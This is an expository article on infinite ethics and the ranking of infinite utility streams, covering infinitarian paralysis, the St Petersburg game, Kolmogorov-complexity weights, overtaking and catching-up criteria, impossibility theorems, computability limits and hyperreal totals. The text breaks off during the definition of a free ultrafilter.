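# Adding up unbounded value over infinite futures: proposals, priors and the limits of computation

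## Infinite totals, unbounded utility and universal priors

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with outcomes whose good and bad have no finite total. Economists face the same problem when they evaluate policies over an endless future, as do decision theorists when they evaluate gambles whose prizes have no upper limit. All three fields normally compare options by adding up their value, a method that fails in these cases.

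Suppose the future never ends and every period in it is worth 1 unit of utility if nobody intervenes. One available act improves the first period by 1 and changes nothing else. Another improves every period by 1. As sequences:

- neither act: (1, 1, 1, 1, …)
- a single benefit: (2, 1, 1, 1, …)
- a benefit at every time: (2, 2, 2, 2, …)

Almost anyone would rank the benefit at every time above the single benefit, and the single benefit above doing nothing. But all three sums are infinite, and the standard theory of sums has only one positive infinity, so it makes the three futures equal. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, compares the ordinary sum to a camera whose sensor has washed out in a bright scene. Averaging over time separates (2, 2, 2, …) from (1, 1, 1, …), but it ranks the single benefit equal to doing nothing, because one extra unit spread over infinitely many periods doesn't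 change the average.

Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, argued that this arithmetic threatens a large family of moral theories. His main target is aggregative consequentialism, on which the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts and acts are evaluated by their effect on that sum. He calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed ε > 0, infinitely many of its parts (lives, say, or experiences) have value at least ε and infinitely many have value at most −ε. Cosmology suggests that our world is probably like this. People can do only a finite amount of good or harm, and a finite change makes no difference to an infinite quantity, so the theory seems to imply that causing a holocaust and preventing one are equally good. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. Doubts about the cosmology don't help much, since any positive probability of a canonically infinite world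 makes the expected totals of all acts the same.

One quick reply is to count what an act adds and ignore how much value was there before. Raising ten people by one unit each then adds ten, so a single benefit like this still counts. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith finds this reply fairly satisfying as far as it goes. But it doesn't help us choose between two acts that each add infinite value, and Carlsmith thinks the serious trouble lies there.

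### An infinite outcome and an unbounded gamble

In the example above, a single outcome has an infinite total, with no uncertainty involved. A gamble can have an infinite expected value even though each of its possible outcomes has a finite value. This happens when the utility scale is unbounded, meaning that values are finite but have no upper limit, and the probabilities shrink too slowly to offset the growing values. People often confuse these two problems, partly because both use the symbol ∞.

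Ordinary uncertainty about extinction is enough to produce the gamble. Suppose civilisation faces a constant risk h of ending each year. It is then sure to end eventually, and its expected duration is about 1/h years. If nobody knows h, and every value between zero and some maximum looks equally likely, the average of 1/h over that range is infinite, because values of h near zero contribute without limit. Since every possible future in this case is finite, Ord argues that economists cannot dismiss the infinities as the result of unrealistically assuming an endless future.

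The two problems also call for different remedies. Discounting later periods gives (1, 1, 1, …) a finite value but does nothing about a gamble that pays out its enormous prizes today. Capping the utility of whole outcomes makes every expected value finite but doesn't settle where an endless stream belongs on the capped scale. Bostrom also points out that someone who dislikes the implications of a personal wager with an infinite prize can say they don't want the prize infinitely much. Defenders of an aggregative theory can't give this reply, because the theory equates a world's value with the sum of the values of its parts, whatever anyone's preferences are.

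### Streams and the order of addition

A utility stream is an infinite sequence of numbers giving how good things are at successive times. Its running total at time t is the sum of the first t entries. If the running totals approach a finite number, the sum converges to that number; otherwise it diverges. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … converges to 1. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … diverges because its running totals grow without limit, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … diverges because its running totals alternate between 1 and 0.

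Comparisons of streams rely mainly on two principles. Under strong Pareto, making one position better and none worse makes the whole better, which is enough to rank the three futures above in the expected order. Under finite anonymity, swapping the utilities of finitely many positions leaves the value of the whole unchanged, so (2, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 2, 1, 1, …) are equally good and living earlier doesn't make anyone count for more. A ranking of all streams can satisfy both of these seemingly harmless principles, but proving that one exists requires the axiom of choice, and no such ranking can be written down explicitly.

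Finite anonymity stops at finitely many swaps for a reason. With a finite list of numbers the order of addition makes no difference. With an infinite list it can. Take the series

$$1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 - \tfrac16 + \dots$$

which converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Now use exactly the same terms, each of them once, but follow every positive term with two negative ones:

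$$\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac14 + \left(\tfrac13 - \tfrac16\right) - \tfrac18 + \dots = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac16 - \tfrac18 + \dots$$

Every term on the right is half of a term in the original series, so the total is now about 0.347.

This happens because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. To reach any target, we can add positive terms until the total passes it, then negative terms until the total falls below it, and keep alternating. The terms shrink toward zero, so the overshoot does too, and the reordered series converges to the target. A series of this kind converges conditionally. If the sum stays finite when every minus sign becomes a plus, the series converges absolutely, and no reordering can change its total.

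Reordering causes worse problems when the terms don't shrink. Carlsmith imagines a world with infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1. Counting one happy person for each unhappy one gives a total of +∞. Counting the same people with three unhappy for each happy one gives −∞, and with two unhappy for each happy one, the running total cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever. Moments have a natural order, from earlier to later, but people and hypotheses about what the world is like do not.

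### Expected utility and the St Petersburg game

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. With infinitely many outcomes, this sum is an infinite series whose terms have no privileged order, so it is best to add the gains and losses separately. If both sums are finite, the expected utility is a finite number that does not depend on the order of the terms. If only the gains sum to infinity, it is +∞, and if only the losses do, it is −∞. If both do, it is undefined.

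The standard example of an infinite expectation is the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. Somebody flips a fair coin until it first lands heads, and if that happens on flip n the player receives $2^n$ units of utility. The probability of this is $2^{-n}$, so each possible length of the game contributes exactly 1 to the expectation:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2 + \tfrac14\cdot 4 + \tfrac18\cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty$$

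If the bank calls off the game after k flips and gives no prize when heads has not come up, the game has an expected value of k units. The full game's expected value is therefore greater than any finite fee, although three plays in four bring in no more than 4 units and only one in 512 brings in more than 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that none of the prizes is infinite, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the puzzle on the ground that nothing could be infinitely good.

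Doubting that anyone could ever offer the game doesn't help much, because any act with a positive probability of leading to it, and no infinite loss to offset it, also has infinite expected value. Ord notes that a half chance of playing, the game itself, and the game with every prize doubled all get the value +∞, so expected value ranks them equal even when one is plainly better.

Grouping also matters here, though more subtly. Listed by the number of flips, the contributions are 1, 1, 1, …, and the running total after N entries is N. Ord also lists them by the size of the prize, with a zero for each prize that the game never pays. This gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, … and a running total of only about $\log_2 N$. Both lists add up to infinity, but their running totals grow at different rates, so any measure of *how* infinite the game is that relies on this growth rate must specify which list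 is used.

### Weights from description length

An obvious way to make an infinite sum manageable is to multiply its terms by weights that have a finite total. One family of proposals takes these weights from the theory of computation and gives more weight to things with shorter descriptions.

A description needs a language, and a universal machine, a computer that can run every program, provides one. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, explains the construction using self-extracting archives, files that carry their own decompression program in front of the compressed data. The universal machine reads its input until it recognises a complete program, then runs that program on the rest. It can therefore use the short descriptions of any other machine V if a program for V is put in front of them. This lengthens each description by the length of that program, a constant that does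 not depend on the thing described.

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x on a chosen universal machine. "Self-delimiting" means that the machine can determine from the program itself where it ends, so no valid program is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over the codewords of any such code is at most 1 (here it is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1). *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves this with a picture in which each codeword of length l covers the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that codeword. These numbers form an interval of length $2^{-l}$. No two of the intervals overlap, so their total length is at most 1.

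If the universal machine reads random bits, each set by a fair coin flip, it runs any particular program of length l with probability $2^{-l}$. The algorithmic probability of x is the total probability of all the programs that output x. It equals $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor, so the shortest program contributes at least a fixed share of it. Summed over every x, these probabilities total less than 1, because some random programs never halt. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure.

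How much weight does this leave for a position far along an endless line? Position n needs a self-delimiting name. The crudest is n zeros followed by a one, which takes 1,001 bits for position 1,000. Bédard gives a much shorter code. Write n in binary and drop the leading 1, which every number has. For 1,000 that leaves the nine digits 111101000. The machine must know to read nine digits, so put that length in front, shortened in the same way: 9 is 1001 in binary, which leaves 001. Finally, announce that this length has three digits by starting with three zeros and a one. The complete name is 000 1 001 111101000, or 16 bits. In general the code takes about

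$$\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + 1$$

bits. A universal machine can decode such names with a fixed program, so K(n) is at most this plus a constant, and for some constant c > 0

$$2^{-K(n)} \ge \frac{c}{n(\log_2 n)^2}$$

for every n from 2 upwards.

The weights decline very slowly. The name of position 1,000,000 takes 28 bits, which corresponds to a weight of about 1 in 270 million before multiplying by the constant. Discounting by one per cent per period would give the same position a weight of around $10^{-4365}$. The formula gives only a lower bound, because some enormous numbers, such as $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions and so get far more weight than their size would suggest. By Kraft's inequality, the weights still have a finite total, so a stream of constant utility has a finite weighted sum. But if the utility at time n grows even as slowly as $\log_2 n$, the weighted terms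 are at least $c/(n\log_2 n)$, whose sum is infinite.

A universal prior applies the same idea to hypotheses. It gives every computable hypothesis ν some positive weight $w_\nu$, usually more if its program is shorter, with weights that total at most 1. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, uses $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$ and predicts data x with the mixture

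$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

This sum is at least as large as each of its terms. So if ν is true, the mixture assigns the actual data at least a fixed fraction $w_\nu$ of the probability that ν assigns them, however long the data sequence is. Its predictions therefore approach those of the true hypothesis, provided that hypothesis is computable. But de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that expected utilities under priors of this kind diverge for every unbounded computable utility function.

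### What a computation can reach

A value can be perfectly well defined and still be out of reach of any computer. Three grades of reach matter here.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program answers it correctly for every input and then stops. Whether n is prime is decidable.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if a computation can approach it from below, even if there is no way to compute how close the estimate is. The weight $2^{-K(x)}$ is the central example. We can approximate it by running all programs in parallel, giving each more and more time, and recording the shortest one that has output x so far. Whenever a shorter one turns up, the estimate of K(x) falls and the estimate of $2^{-K(x)}$ rises, as Gács (2021) observes in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*. The estimate becomes exactly right after some finite time, but the procedure doesn't show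 when this has happened, because a shorter program that will output x may still be running.

No method avoids this. Shen gives the standard proof, which is based on the puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can define in twelve words". If a program could compute K, another program could go through all strings until it found one with complexity above m, and print it. This second program would need to contain only the number m and a fixed amount of code, so its length would be roughly log m. For large m, that is far less than m, which is a contradiction because the printed string has no description of m bits or fewer.

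The weakest grade is limit computability, where the computation may revise its answer up or down and eventually settles, with no signal that it has. Solomonoff's universal prior, the probability that a machine fed with coin flips produces output beginning with x, is only a semimeasure because some programs stop producing output. Turning it into a true probability requires dividing out the part lost to those programs. The numerator and denominator can each be approximated only from below, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. Hutter reports that the corrected version is limit computable but no longer lower semicomputable.

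The grades of computability matter for choice as well as for calculation. If an act's value is lower semicomputable, each stage of the computation gives a guaranteed minimum for it. But a higher current estimate for act A than for act B does not show that A is better, because the estimate for B may still rise. If the value is only limit computable, the stages do not provide even a guaranteed minimum.

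### Where the weights sit

The formula $2^{-K}$ can do three quite different jobs, depending on what K describes.

A theory can assign weights to the times within one future. Discounting does this, and so would a rule that weighted time n in proportion to $2^{-K(n)}$. These weights determine how much welfare at a given moment matters, and they give (1, 1, 1, …) a finite value. Sometimes a discount rate instead represents the chance that the world will have ended before a given moment. The weights then apply to hypotheses about how long the world lasts, and they don't imply that later people count for less.

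We can also weight persons or single experiences. UDASSA, for example, counts momentary experiences in proportion to their algorithmic probability. Even without weights, evaluating a world person by person instead of time by time can change the verdict. Carlsmith adapts an example that Cain published in 1995, in which infinitely many immortal people all start out happy. On day 1 the first person becomes permanently sad, on day 2 the second does, and so on. On any given day only finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy, but each person has finitely many happy days followed by infinitely many sad ones. The world therefore looks splendid day by day but terrible person by person. Carlsmith favors the person-by-person verdict and would rather live in the mirror-image world, where everybody starts out sad and becomes happy one at a time.

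Finally, an agent can assign weights to hypotheses about which world is actual. These weights are probabilities, which change with evidence and don't affect the value of any world. If the agent is certain that the future is (1, 1, 1, …), no prior over worlds will make that future's total finite. Conversely, weights on times don't guarantee a finite expected value if the agent considers infinitely many hypotheses that predict ever larger amounts of good for tomorrow.

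### Four questions for any proposal

Proposals for ranking infinite or unbounded outcomes fail in different ways, and four questions bring most of the failures out.

1. **Is the value defined?** The plain total of (1, 1, 1, …) is at least +∞. The plain total of infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1 is nothing at all until somebody fixes an order. Some proposals assign no values and only compare outcomes in pairs, and for them the question is which pairs they leave unranked.

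2. **Does a best act exist?** Every option can have a definite finite value without any of them being best. Someone who may name any whole number, and will receive that many units of utility, does better with n + 1 than with n, whatever n is. The instruction to choose the best act is then impossible to follow.

3. **Could any computation find the value, or approximate it?** A ranking may exist only by the axiom of choice, or may depend on quantities like K(x) that a program can approach but never certify. It makes a practical difference whether an approximation comes with a known margin of error.

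4. **Does the ranking survive another order of addition, another set of weights or another prior?** Changing the universal machine, for example, multiplies each algorithmic weight by a factor that stays between two positive constants. That cannot make an absolutely convergent sum diverge, but it can reverse which of two finite totals is the larger.

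## Comparing futures by their running totals

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments, a practice he blamed on "weakness of the imagination", so every sensible plan had an infinite total. He therefore assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and added up how far each period falls short of it. Suppose bliss is 1 unit per period. The stream (0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …) falls short by 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 units, while (0, 0, 1/2, 3/4, …) falls short by 3. The first stream is better because its shortfall is smaller, although both streams have infinite totals.

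Ramsey's method requires a bliss level and streams that approach it quickly. In 1965 the economists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker removed both requirements by comparing running totals directly. Under their overtaking criterion, stream A is better than stream B if A's running total is higher at every time after some point. In the example above, the better stream's lead grows toward 1 unit, so the overtaking criterion ranks the two streams the same way Ramsey's method does.

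The catching-up criterion requires slightly less, so it ranks more pairs. It counts x as at least as good as y if, from some point on, the running total of x is never lower than that of y. If the same is not true with x and y swapped, x is strictly better.

Both criteria satisfy strong Pareto, because an improvement in one period raises every running total from then on. They also satisfy finite anonymity, because swapping the values of finitely many periods leaves the running totals unchanged after the last swapped period.

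### Three pairs of streams

In the stream (0, 3, 1, 1, 1, …), the first generation gives up 1 unit relative to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …) so that the second can gain 2. Strong Pareto can't rank these streams, since each is better for one generation. But the gap between their running totals is −1, 1, 1, 1, …, so the stream with the sacrifice overtakes the other at time 2 and stays ahead.

The gap between the running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Neither stream overtakes the other, because the gap keeps returning to zero. Catching-up ranks the first stream strictly better, because it is never behind and is ahead half the time. This ranking isn't obviously right, since each stream delivers exactly 1 unit in every pair of periods. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, contrasts catching-up with a fixed-step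 version that checks the running totals only at every k-th period, for some k. With k = 2, the two streams come out equal.

Strong Pareto prevents us from getting the same result by treating all reorderings of a stream as equally good, including those that move infinitely many entries. The stream (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) is better than (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) in the second period and worse in none, yet both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so each is a reordering of the other.

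The third pair is (1, 0, 3, 0, 5, 0, …) and (0, 2, 0, 4, 0, 6, …). Their differences form the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, an example that Ord uses of a badly behaved sum, and the gap in running totals is

$$1,\ -1,\ 2,\ -2,\ 3,\ -3,\ \dots$$

The two streams alternate in the lead at every step, and each stream's lead is larger than its previous one, so neither overtaking nor catching-up ranks them. The fixed-step version does, but its ranking depends on when counting starts, which should be irrelevant. With k = 2, it compares the totals only at every second step, where the gaps are −1, −2, −3, … and favour the second stream. Adding a period of zero utility to the start of both streams changes those gaps to 1, 2, 3, …, which favour the first.

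Unranked pairs are common. Suppose a fair coin decides every entry of two streams of 0s and 1s. At each step, the gap between their running totals rises by 1 with probability 1/4, falls by 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays the same. With probability 1, this random walk is positive infinitely often and negative infinitely often, so the probability that either criterion ranks the two streams is zero.

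### No numerical scale for all streams

Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous rule can rank every pair of streams while respecting strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Continuity means roughly that tiny changes in utilities never reverse a strict ranking. Diamond counted two streams as close only if their utilities are close in every period at once.

The conflict is easiest to see with a looser notion of closeness that compares streams one period at a time. Finite anonymity makes the streams (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …), … equally good. In any given period their utility is eventually 0, so they approach (0, 0, 0, …), which strong Pareto ranks below all of them. Diamond's theorem is harder to prove because these streams don't get close to (0, 0, 0, …) in his sense, since each still has a period with utility 1.

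*Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) showed that dropping the continuity requirement doesn't make a numerical scale possible. Even if the only possible utilities are 0 and 1, no function assigns a real number to every stream while satisfying both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

1. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$, in any order.
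2. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream with a 1 at every time n for which $r_n < p$ and a 0 at every other time. There are infinitely many rationals on each side of p, so x(p) has infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s.
3. Let y(p) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By strong Pareto, W(x(p)) is less than W(y(p)), so these two values mark out an interval on the number line.
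4. Now take a larger number q. The stream x(q) has a 1 wherever x(p) does, and infinitely many more, because infinitely many rationals lie between p and q. It follows that W(y(p)) is less than W(x(q)). If x(q) also has a 1 at the time where we changed x(p), strong Pareto gives this immediately. If it doesn't, swap the extra 1 in y(p) with a 0 at some time where x(q) has a 1. Finite anonymity keeps the value of y(p) the same, and x(q) is now better at some times and worse at none.
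5. The interval for p therefore lies entirely below the interval for q. This gives us a separate interval for every real number between 0 and 1. But each interval contains a rational number, and there are far fewer rationals than reals, so this is impossible.

The proof leaves open whether such a ranking exists, but shows that it would have too many separate steps to fit on the real line. This is one reason to try a larger number system, as Ord does with hyperreal numbers. Dropping finite anonymity wouldn't help. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no real-valued function goes up whenever one stream overtakes another. The same intervals show why, since y(p) overtakes x(p), and x(q) overtakes y(p) because the infinitely many additional 1s in x(q) eventually outweigh the single extra 1 in y(p).

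### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

A complete ranking does exist if it doesn't have to assign each future a number, as Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980. He started with an incomplete ranking, on which x beats y if we can reorder finitely many entries of x so that it is at least as good as y in every period and better in at least one. He then used a general theorem that any incomplete ranking of this sort can be extended to a complete one. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. Here, those choices settle how to rank the pairs that the incomplete ranking leaves open.

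In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) proved that this reliance is unavoidable when per-period utilities can take any value from 0 to 1. He called a complete ranking "ethical" if it satisfies finite anonymity and prefers a stream that is better in every period, which is a weaker demand than strong Pareto. Any such ranking produces a non-measurable set, one to which no consistent notion of size or probability applies. Robert Solovay had already constructed a version of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. It lacks the full axiom of choice but keeps the axiom of dependent choice, which permits an endless sequence of successive choices and is enough for almost all of classical analysis and formal economics. The ordinary tools of those fields therefore cannot prove that an ethical ranking exists, and Zame showed that no explicit description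 can be proved to define one.

Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. A collection of infinite sets of whole numbers is Ramsey if there is an infinite set whose infinite subsets are either all in the collection or all outside it. Collections that can be described in ordinary terms are Ramsey, and proving that a non-Ramsey collection exists requires the axiom of choice. Lauwers proved that any complete ranking satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity would yield a non-Ramsey collection. An explicit rule that satisfies both principles must therefore leave some pairs unranked, as overtaking does. In 2011 Ram Sewak Dubey extended the result to rankings that need only prefer one stream to another when it is better in every period, provided the set of possible utilities is rich enough.

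People still sometimes cite a stronger claim from Zame's paper, that any ranking with finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs without a strict ranking, but this claim is false. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction by Greinecker and Nielsen with the same title as the original, adapts Svensson's argument to produce a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and has almost no ties. Zame had shown that the set of pairs in which x wins contains no measurable set of positive size, and that the same is true of the set in which y wins. He then concluded that it is also true of the two sets combined, which doesn't follow if they are non-measurable. The step is valid for explicit rules like overtaking, where the sets are measurable, and his other theorems use it only when the sets are assumed to be measurable.

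### Asking for less than strong Pareto

One response to the impossibility results is to weaken strong Pareto so that it applies only to larger improvements. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, settle one of the open cases about how much weakening makes a numerical scale possible, and collect the earlier answers. In each row below, the scale must respect finite anonymity and go up whenever no period gets worse and the improvement is of the stated kind.

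| Periods that improve | Sets of per-period utilities that allow a numerical scale |
|---|---|
| At least one | None with two or more levels |
| Infinitely many | None with two or more levels |
| All except a set whose share of the timeline shrinks to zero | Finite sets only |
| All but finitely many | Sets that contain no copy of the integers |
| Every one | Sets that contain no copy of the integers |

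Dubey and Laguzzi's own result is the case where all but finitely many periods improve. A "copy of the integers" is a chain of utility levels with no lowest and no highest member. The whole interval from 0 to 1 contains one, for example

$$\dots < \tfrac18 < \tfrac14 < \tfrac12 < \tfrac34 < \tfrac78 < \dots$$

so it doesn't allow a numerical scale. The set {1, 2, 3, …} does allow one, although its utilities have no upper limit. What matters is how the levels are arranged, and bounded utilities can be worse than unbounded ones.

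They also give an explicit scale for the utilities 1, 2, 3, …, which first compares the number of periods with utility 1 in each stream. The stream with fewer is better. If the numbers are equal and finite, the scale compares the number of periods with utility 2, and so on. If it reaches a utility that occurs infinitely often in both streams, the comparison stops and the streams are equally good.

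This satisfies the axioms, but it is a strange way to evaluate a future. It ranks (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 100, 100, …), because a single period at the lowest level outweighs a gain of 98 units in every other period. It also ranks (1, 2, 1, 2, …) no higher than (1, 1, 1, 1, …), because both contain infinitely many 1s. So a scale can have these properties without being anything like a total.

Where the possible utilities do contain a copy of the integers, there is no numerical scale, and Dubey and Laguzzi show that there is no explicit complete ranking either. Every complete ranking that respects finite anonymity and prefers improvements in all but finitely many periods yields a non-Ramsey collection, so nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly. Under these two axioms, then, either there is an explicit numerical formula or there is no explicit complete ranking.

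### Long-run averages

The long-run average of a stream is the number that its running total divided by the time approaches, if there is one. Ranking by averages is explicit and numerical, and it treats all periods equally. Nakamura asks which principles lead to it. His Pareto condition covers only cases in which every period improves by at least some fixed amount. He combines it with finite anonymity, continuity and two further axioms:

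- Adding the same amount to the same period in both streams never changes their ranking.
- Suppose we cut both streams off at time T and fill the rest of each with its own average up to T. If x is at least as good as y after this replacement for every sufficiently large T, then x is at least as good as y.

Among streams that have a long-run average, the only complete ranking that satisfies all five principles is the ranking by averages. This is because finite anonymity and the first extra axiom together imply that moving a unit of utility from one period to another doesn't change a stream's value. We can therefore even out the first T periods of each stream and compare only the averages over those periods. The second extra axiom then extends this comparison to the full streams.

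A benefit to finitely many periods doesn't change the long-run average, whether it reaches one period or a trillion. Some infinite benefits don't change it either. Adding 1 unit in periods 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on adds an infinite total but nothing to the average, because the improved periods become too sparse. Adding 1/t units in every period t also adds an infinite total, and makes every generation better off, but leaves the average unchanged. People who object to discounting because it neglects the distant future may find averaging worse, since it gives no weight to any finite stretch of time, including all of recorded history.

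Some streams have no long-run average. For example, a stream might have one period of utility 1, two of utility 0, four of utility 1, eight of utility 0, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. Its running average swings forever between values near 2/3 and exactly 1/3. Nakamura's axioms allow several rankings of such streams. We could rank them by the lowest value to which the running average keeps returning, or by the highest. Using the lowest value puts this stream below a constant 1/2, while using the highest puts it above. Both rules are explicit, and if catching-up counts one stream as at least as good as another, neither rule ranks it lower.

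### A cake that nobody should finish

The overtaking criterion may also leave anyone who wants to act on it without a best plan, even where it ranks many plans. The standard example is the economist David Gale's cake-eating problem, from the 1960s. An immortal agent has one cake, which neither grows nor spoils, and must decide how much to eat in each period. Suppose that eating an amount $c$ in a period gives $\sqrt{c}$ units of utility, so each extra bite in that period is worth less than the one before.

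If the agent eats the cake in one period, the total is 1. Four equal slices over four periods give $4\sqrt{1/4} = 2$, and n equal slices give $\sqrt n$. Each longer plan eventually overtakes the shorter ones.

Every plan loses to another. Suppose a plan allots different amounts to two periods. Splitting their combined amount equally raises the total, because the extra bites are worth more in the period that had less. The improved plan is ahead once both periods have passed, and it stays ahead. This argument fails only for plans that allot the same amount to every period. But a finite cake can't provide the same positive amount forever, so that amount must be zero, and never eating loses to any plan that includes a bite.

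This example shows Diamond's discontinuity. The plan with n equal slices gets better as n increases, but its utility in every period shrinks toward zero. The streams approach (0, 0, 0, …), the worst outcome available, even in Diamond's strict sense of closeness. An agent that keeps switching to a better plan before it takes the first bite will never eat any of the cake.

Whether we can settle for a nearly best plan depends on the utility function. With $\sqrt c$ the totals have no upper limit, so for any plan and any margin, some other plan is better by more than that margin. If eating c gives $c/(1+c)$ instead, n equal slices give a total of $n/(n+1)$. The totals approach 1 but no plan reaches it, so there is still no best plan. But 99 slices already give 0.99, so we lose very little by choosing a good plan.

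### Can a program tell which stream overtakes?

The theorems about complete rankings concern all streams, including those that no rule could generate. An agent that considers only futures described by computer programs has countably many streams to rank, because every computable stream appears somewhere on a list of all programs. Countability removes both of the earlier obstacles.

We can extend catching-up to a complete ranking by going through the pairs of streams in the order of the list. Whenever the rankings so far don't settle a pair, we rank the stream with the earlier program higher and add whatever follows by transitivity. The result ranks every pair and never reverses a ranking from catching-up. It can also be represented numerically by giving each stream x the sum of $2^{-n}$ over every n for which x is at least as good as the n-th stream on the list. None of this requires the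 axiom of choice. But the ranking of the pairs that catching-up doesn't settle is arbitrary, because another programming language would put the programs in another order.

No computer can carry out all of these comparisons. For any program, we can define a stream with utility 1 at the moment the program halts and 0 at every other time. Strong Pareto alone makes this stream better than (0, 0, 0, …) if the program halts, and the two streams are identical if it runs forever. A general method for comparing streams could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever halts. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

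Overtaking is harder still. Imagine a program that runs forever and from time to time lists a new item. We want to know whether its list is finite. Build two streams x and y so that the gap between their running totals is 1, except at stages where the program lists a new item, when it is 0. Entries of 0 and 1 are enough for this. To open the gap, give x a 1 and y a 0; to close it, do the reverse; to leave it as it is, give both a 0. If the program lists its only item at stage 3, for instance, the streams are

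$$x = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, \dots), \qquad y = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$$

and the gap is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, …. When the list is finite, the gap equals 1 at every stage after the last item, so x overtakes y. When the list is infinite, the gap keeps returning to 0 and x never overtakes y for good. So x overtakes y exactly when the list is finite.

Even limit computation cannot answer this question for every pair of streams. Suppose a procedure that may revise its answer always settled on the right one eventually. Because a program can refer to its own code, some program could run the procedure on the two streams built from the program's own list. At each stage, the program lists a new item if the procedure's current answer is "x overtakes y", and otherwise lists nothing. If the procedure settles on "x overtakes y", the list is infinite, so x does not overtake y and the answer is wrong. If it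 settles on "x does not overtake y", the list is finite, so x does overtake y and the answer is also wrong.

By a standard theorem, limit computation can answer exactly those yes-or-no questions that an ordinary computer could answer with access to solutions of the halting problem. So even that access would not be enough to decide overtaking. With it, the computer could confirm overtaking whenever it occurs, by checking for each time T whether x ever loses its lead after T and stopping as soon as the answer is no. But if x never overtakes y, the search goes on forever. Catching-up is no easier to decide, because if we make the gap 0 by default and −1 whenever the program lists an item, x is at least as good as y exactly when the list is finite.

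These results are about arbitrary programs, and many particular comparisons are easy. For example, if two streams eventually repeat the same blocks of utilities, we only need to check whether the gap between their running totals grows, shrinks or returns to the same value over one common cycle. Comparing long-run averages is of intermediate difficulty. Any finite beginning of a stream gives no information about its average, but if two computable streams have different averages, their running averages eventually settle into the right order, so a limit computation can find the better stream.

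## Infinite totals as hyperreal numbers

The overtaking criterion ranks pairs of futures without giving a value to either. To assign values, we need more than one infinite number, and the hyperreal numbers include many. They extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal quantities that obey ordinary arithmetic, so an infinite hyperreal gets larger when we add 1 to it. The logician Abraham Robinson developed them in the 1960s as a new foundation for calculus.

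Pivato's *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (2008) used hyperreal numbers to define a total for every utility stream, even one that grows exponentially. Ord had suggested the same approach to Bostrom in 2004, and Bostrom tried it in *Infinite Ethics*. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord develops it further and applies it to gambles as well as streams.

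### What a free ultrafilter decides

A hyperreal number starts out as an infinite sequence of real numbers. Addition and multiplication go entry by entry, and the constant sequence (r, r, r, …) stands for the real number r. But sequences alone don't behave like numbers. Bostrom gives the pair

$$a = (1, 0, 1, 0, \dots), \qquad b = (0, 1, 0, 1, \dots)$$

Neither a nor b is larger in every position, and their product is (0, 0, 0, …). In ordinary arithmetic a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either a or b has to equal zero.

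A free ultrafilter makes this choice, and every other choice of the same kind. It is a collection of sets of positions, which we call "large", that meets three conditions:

- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets.

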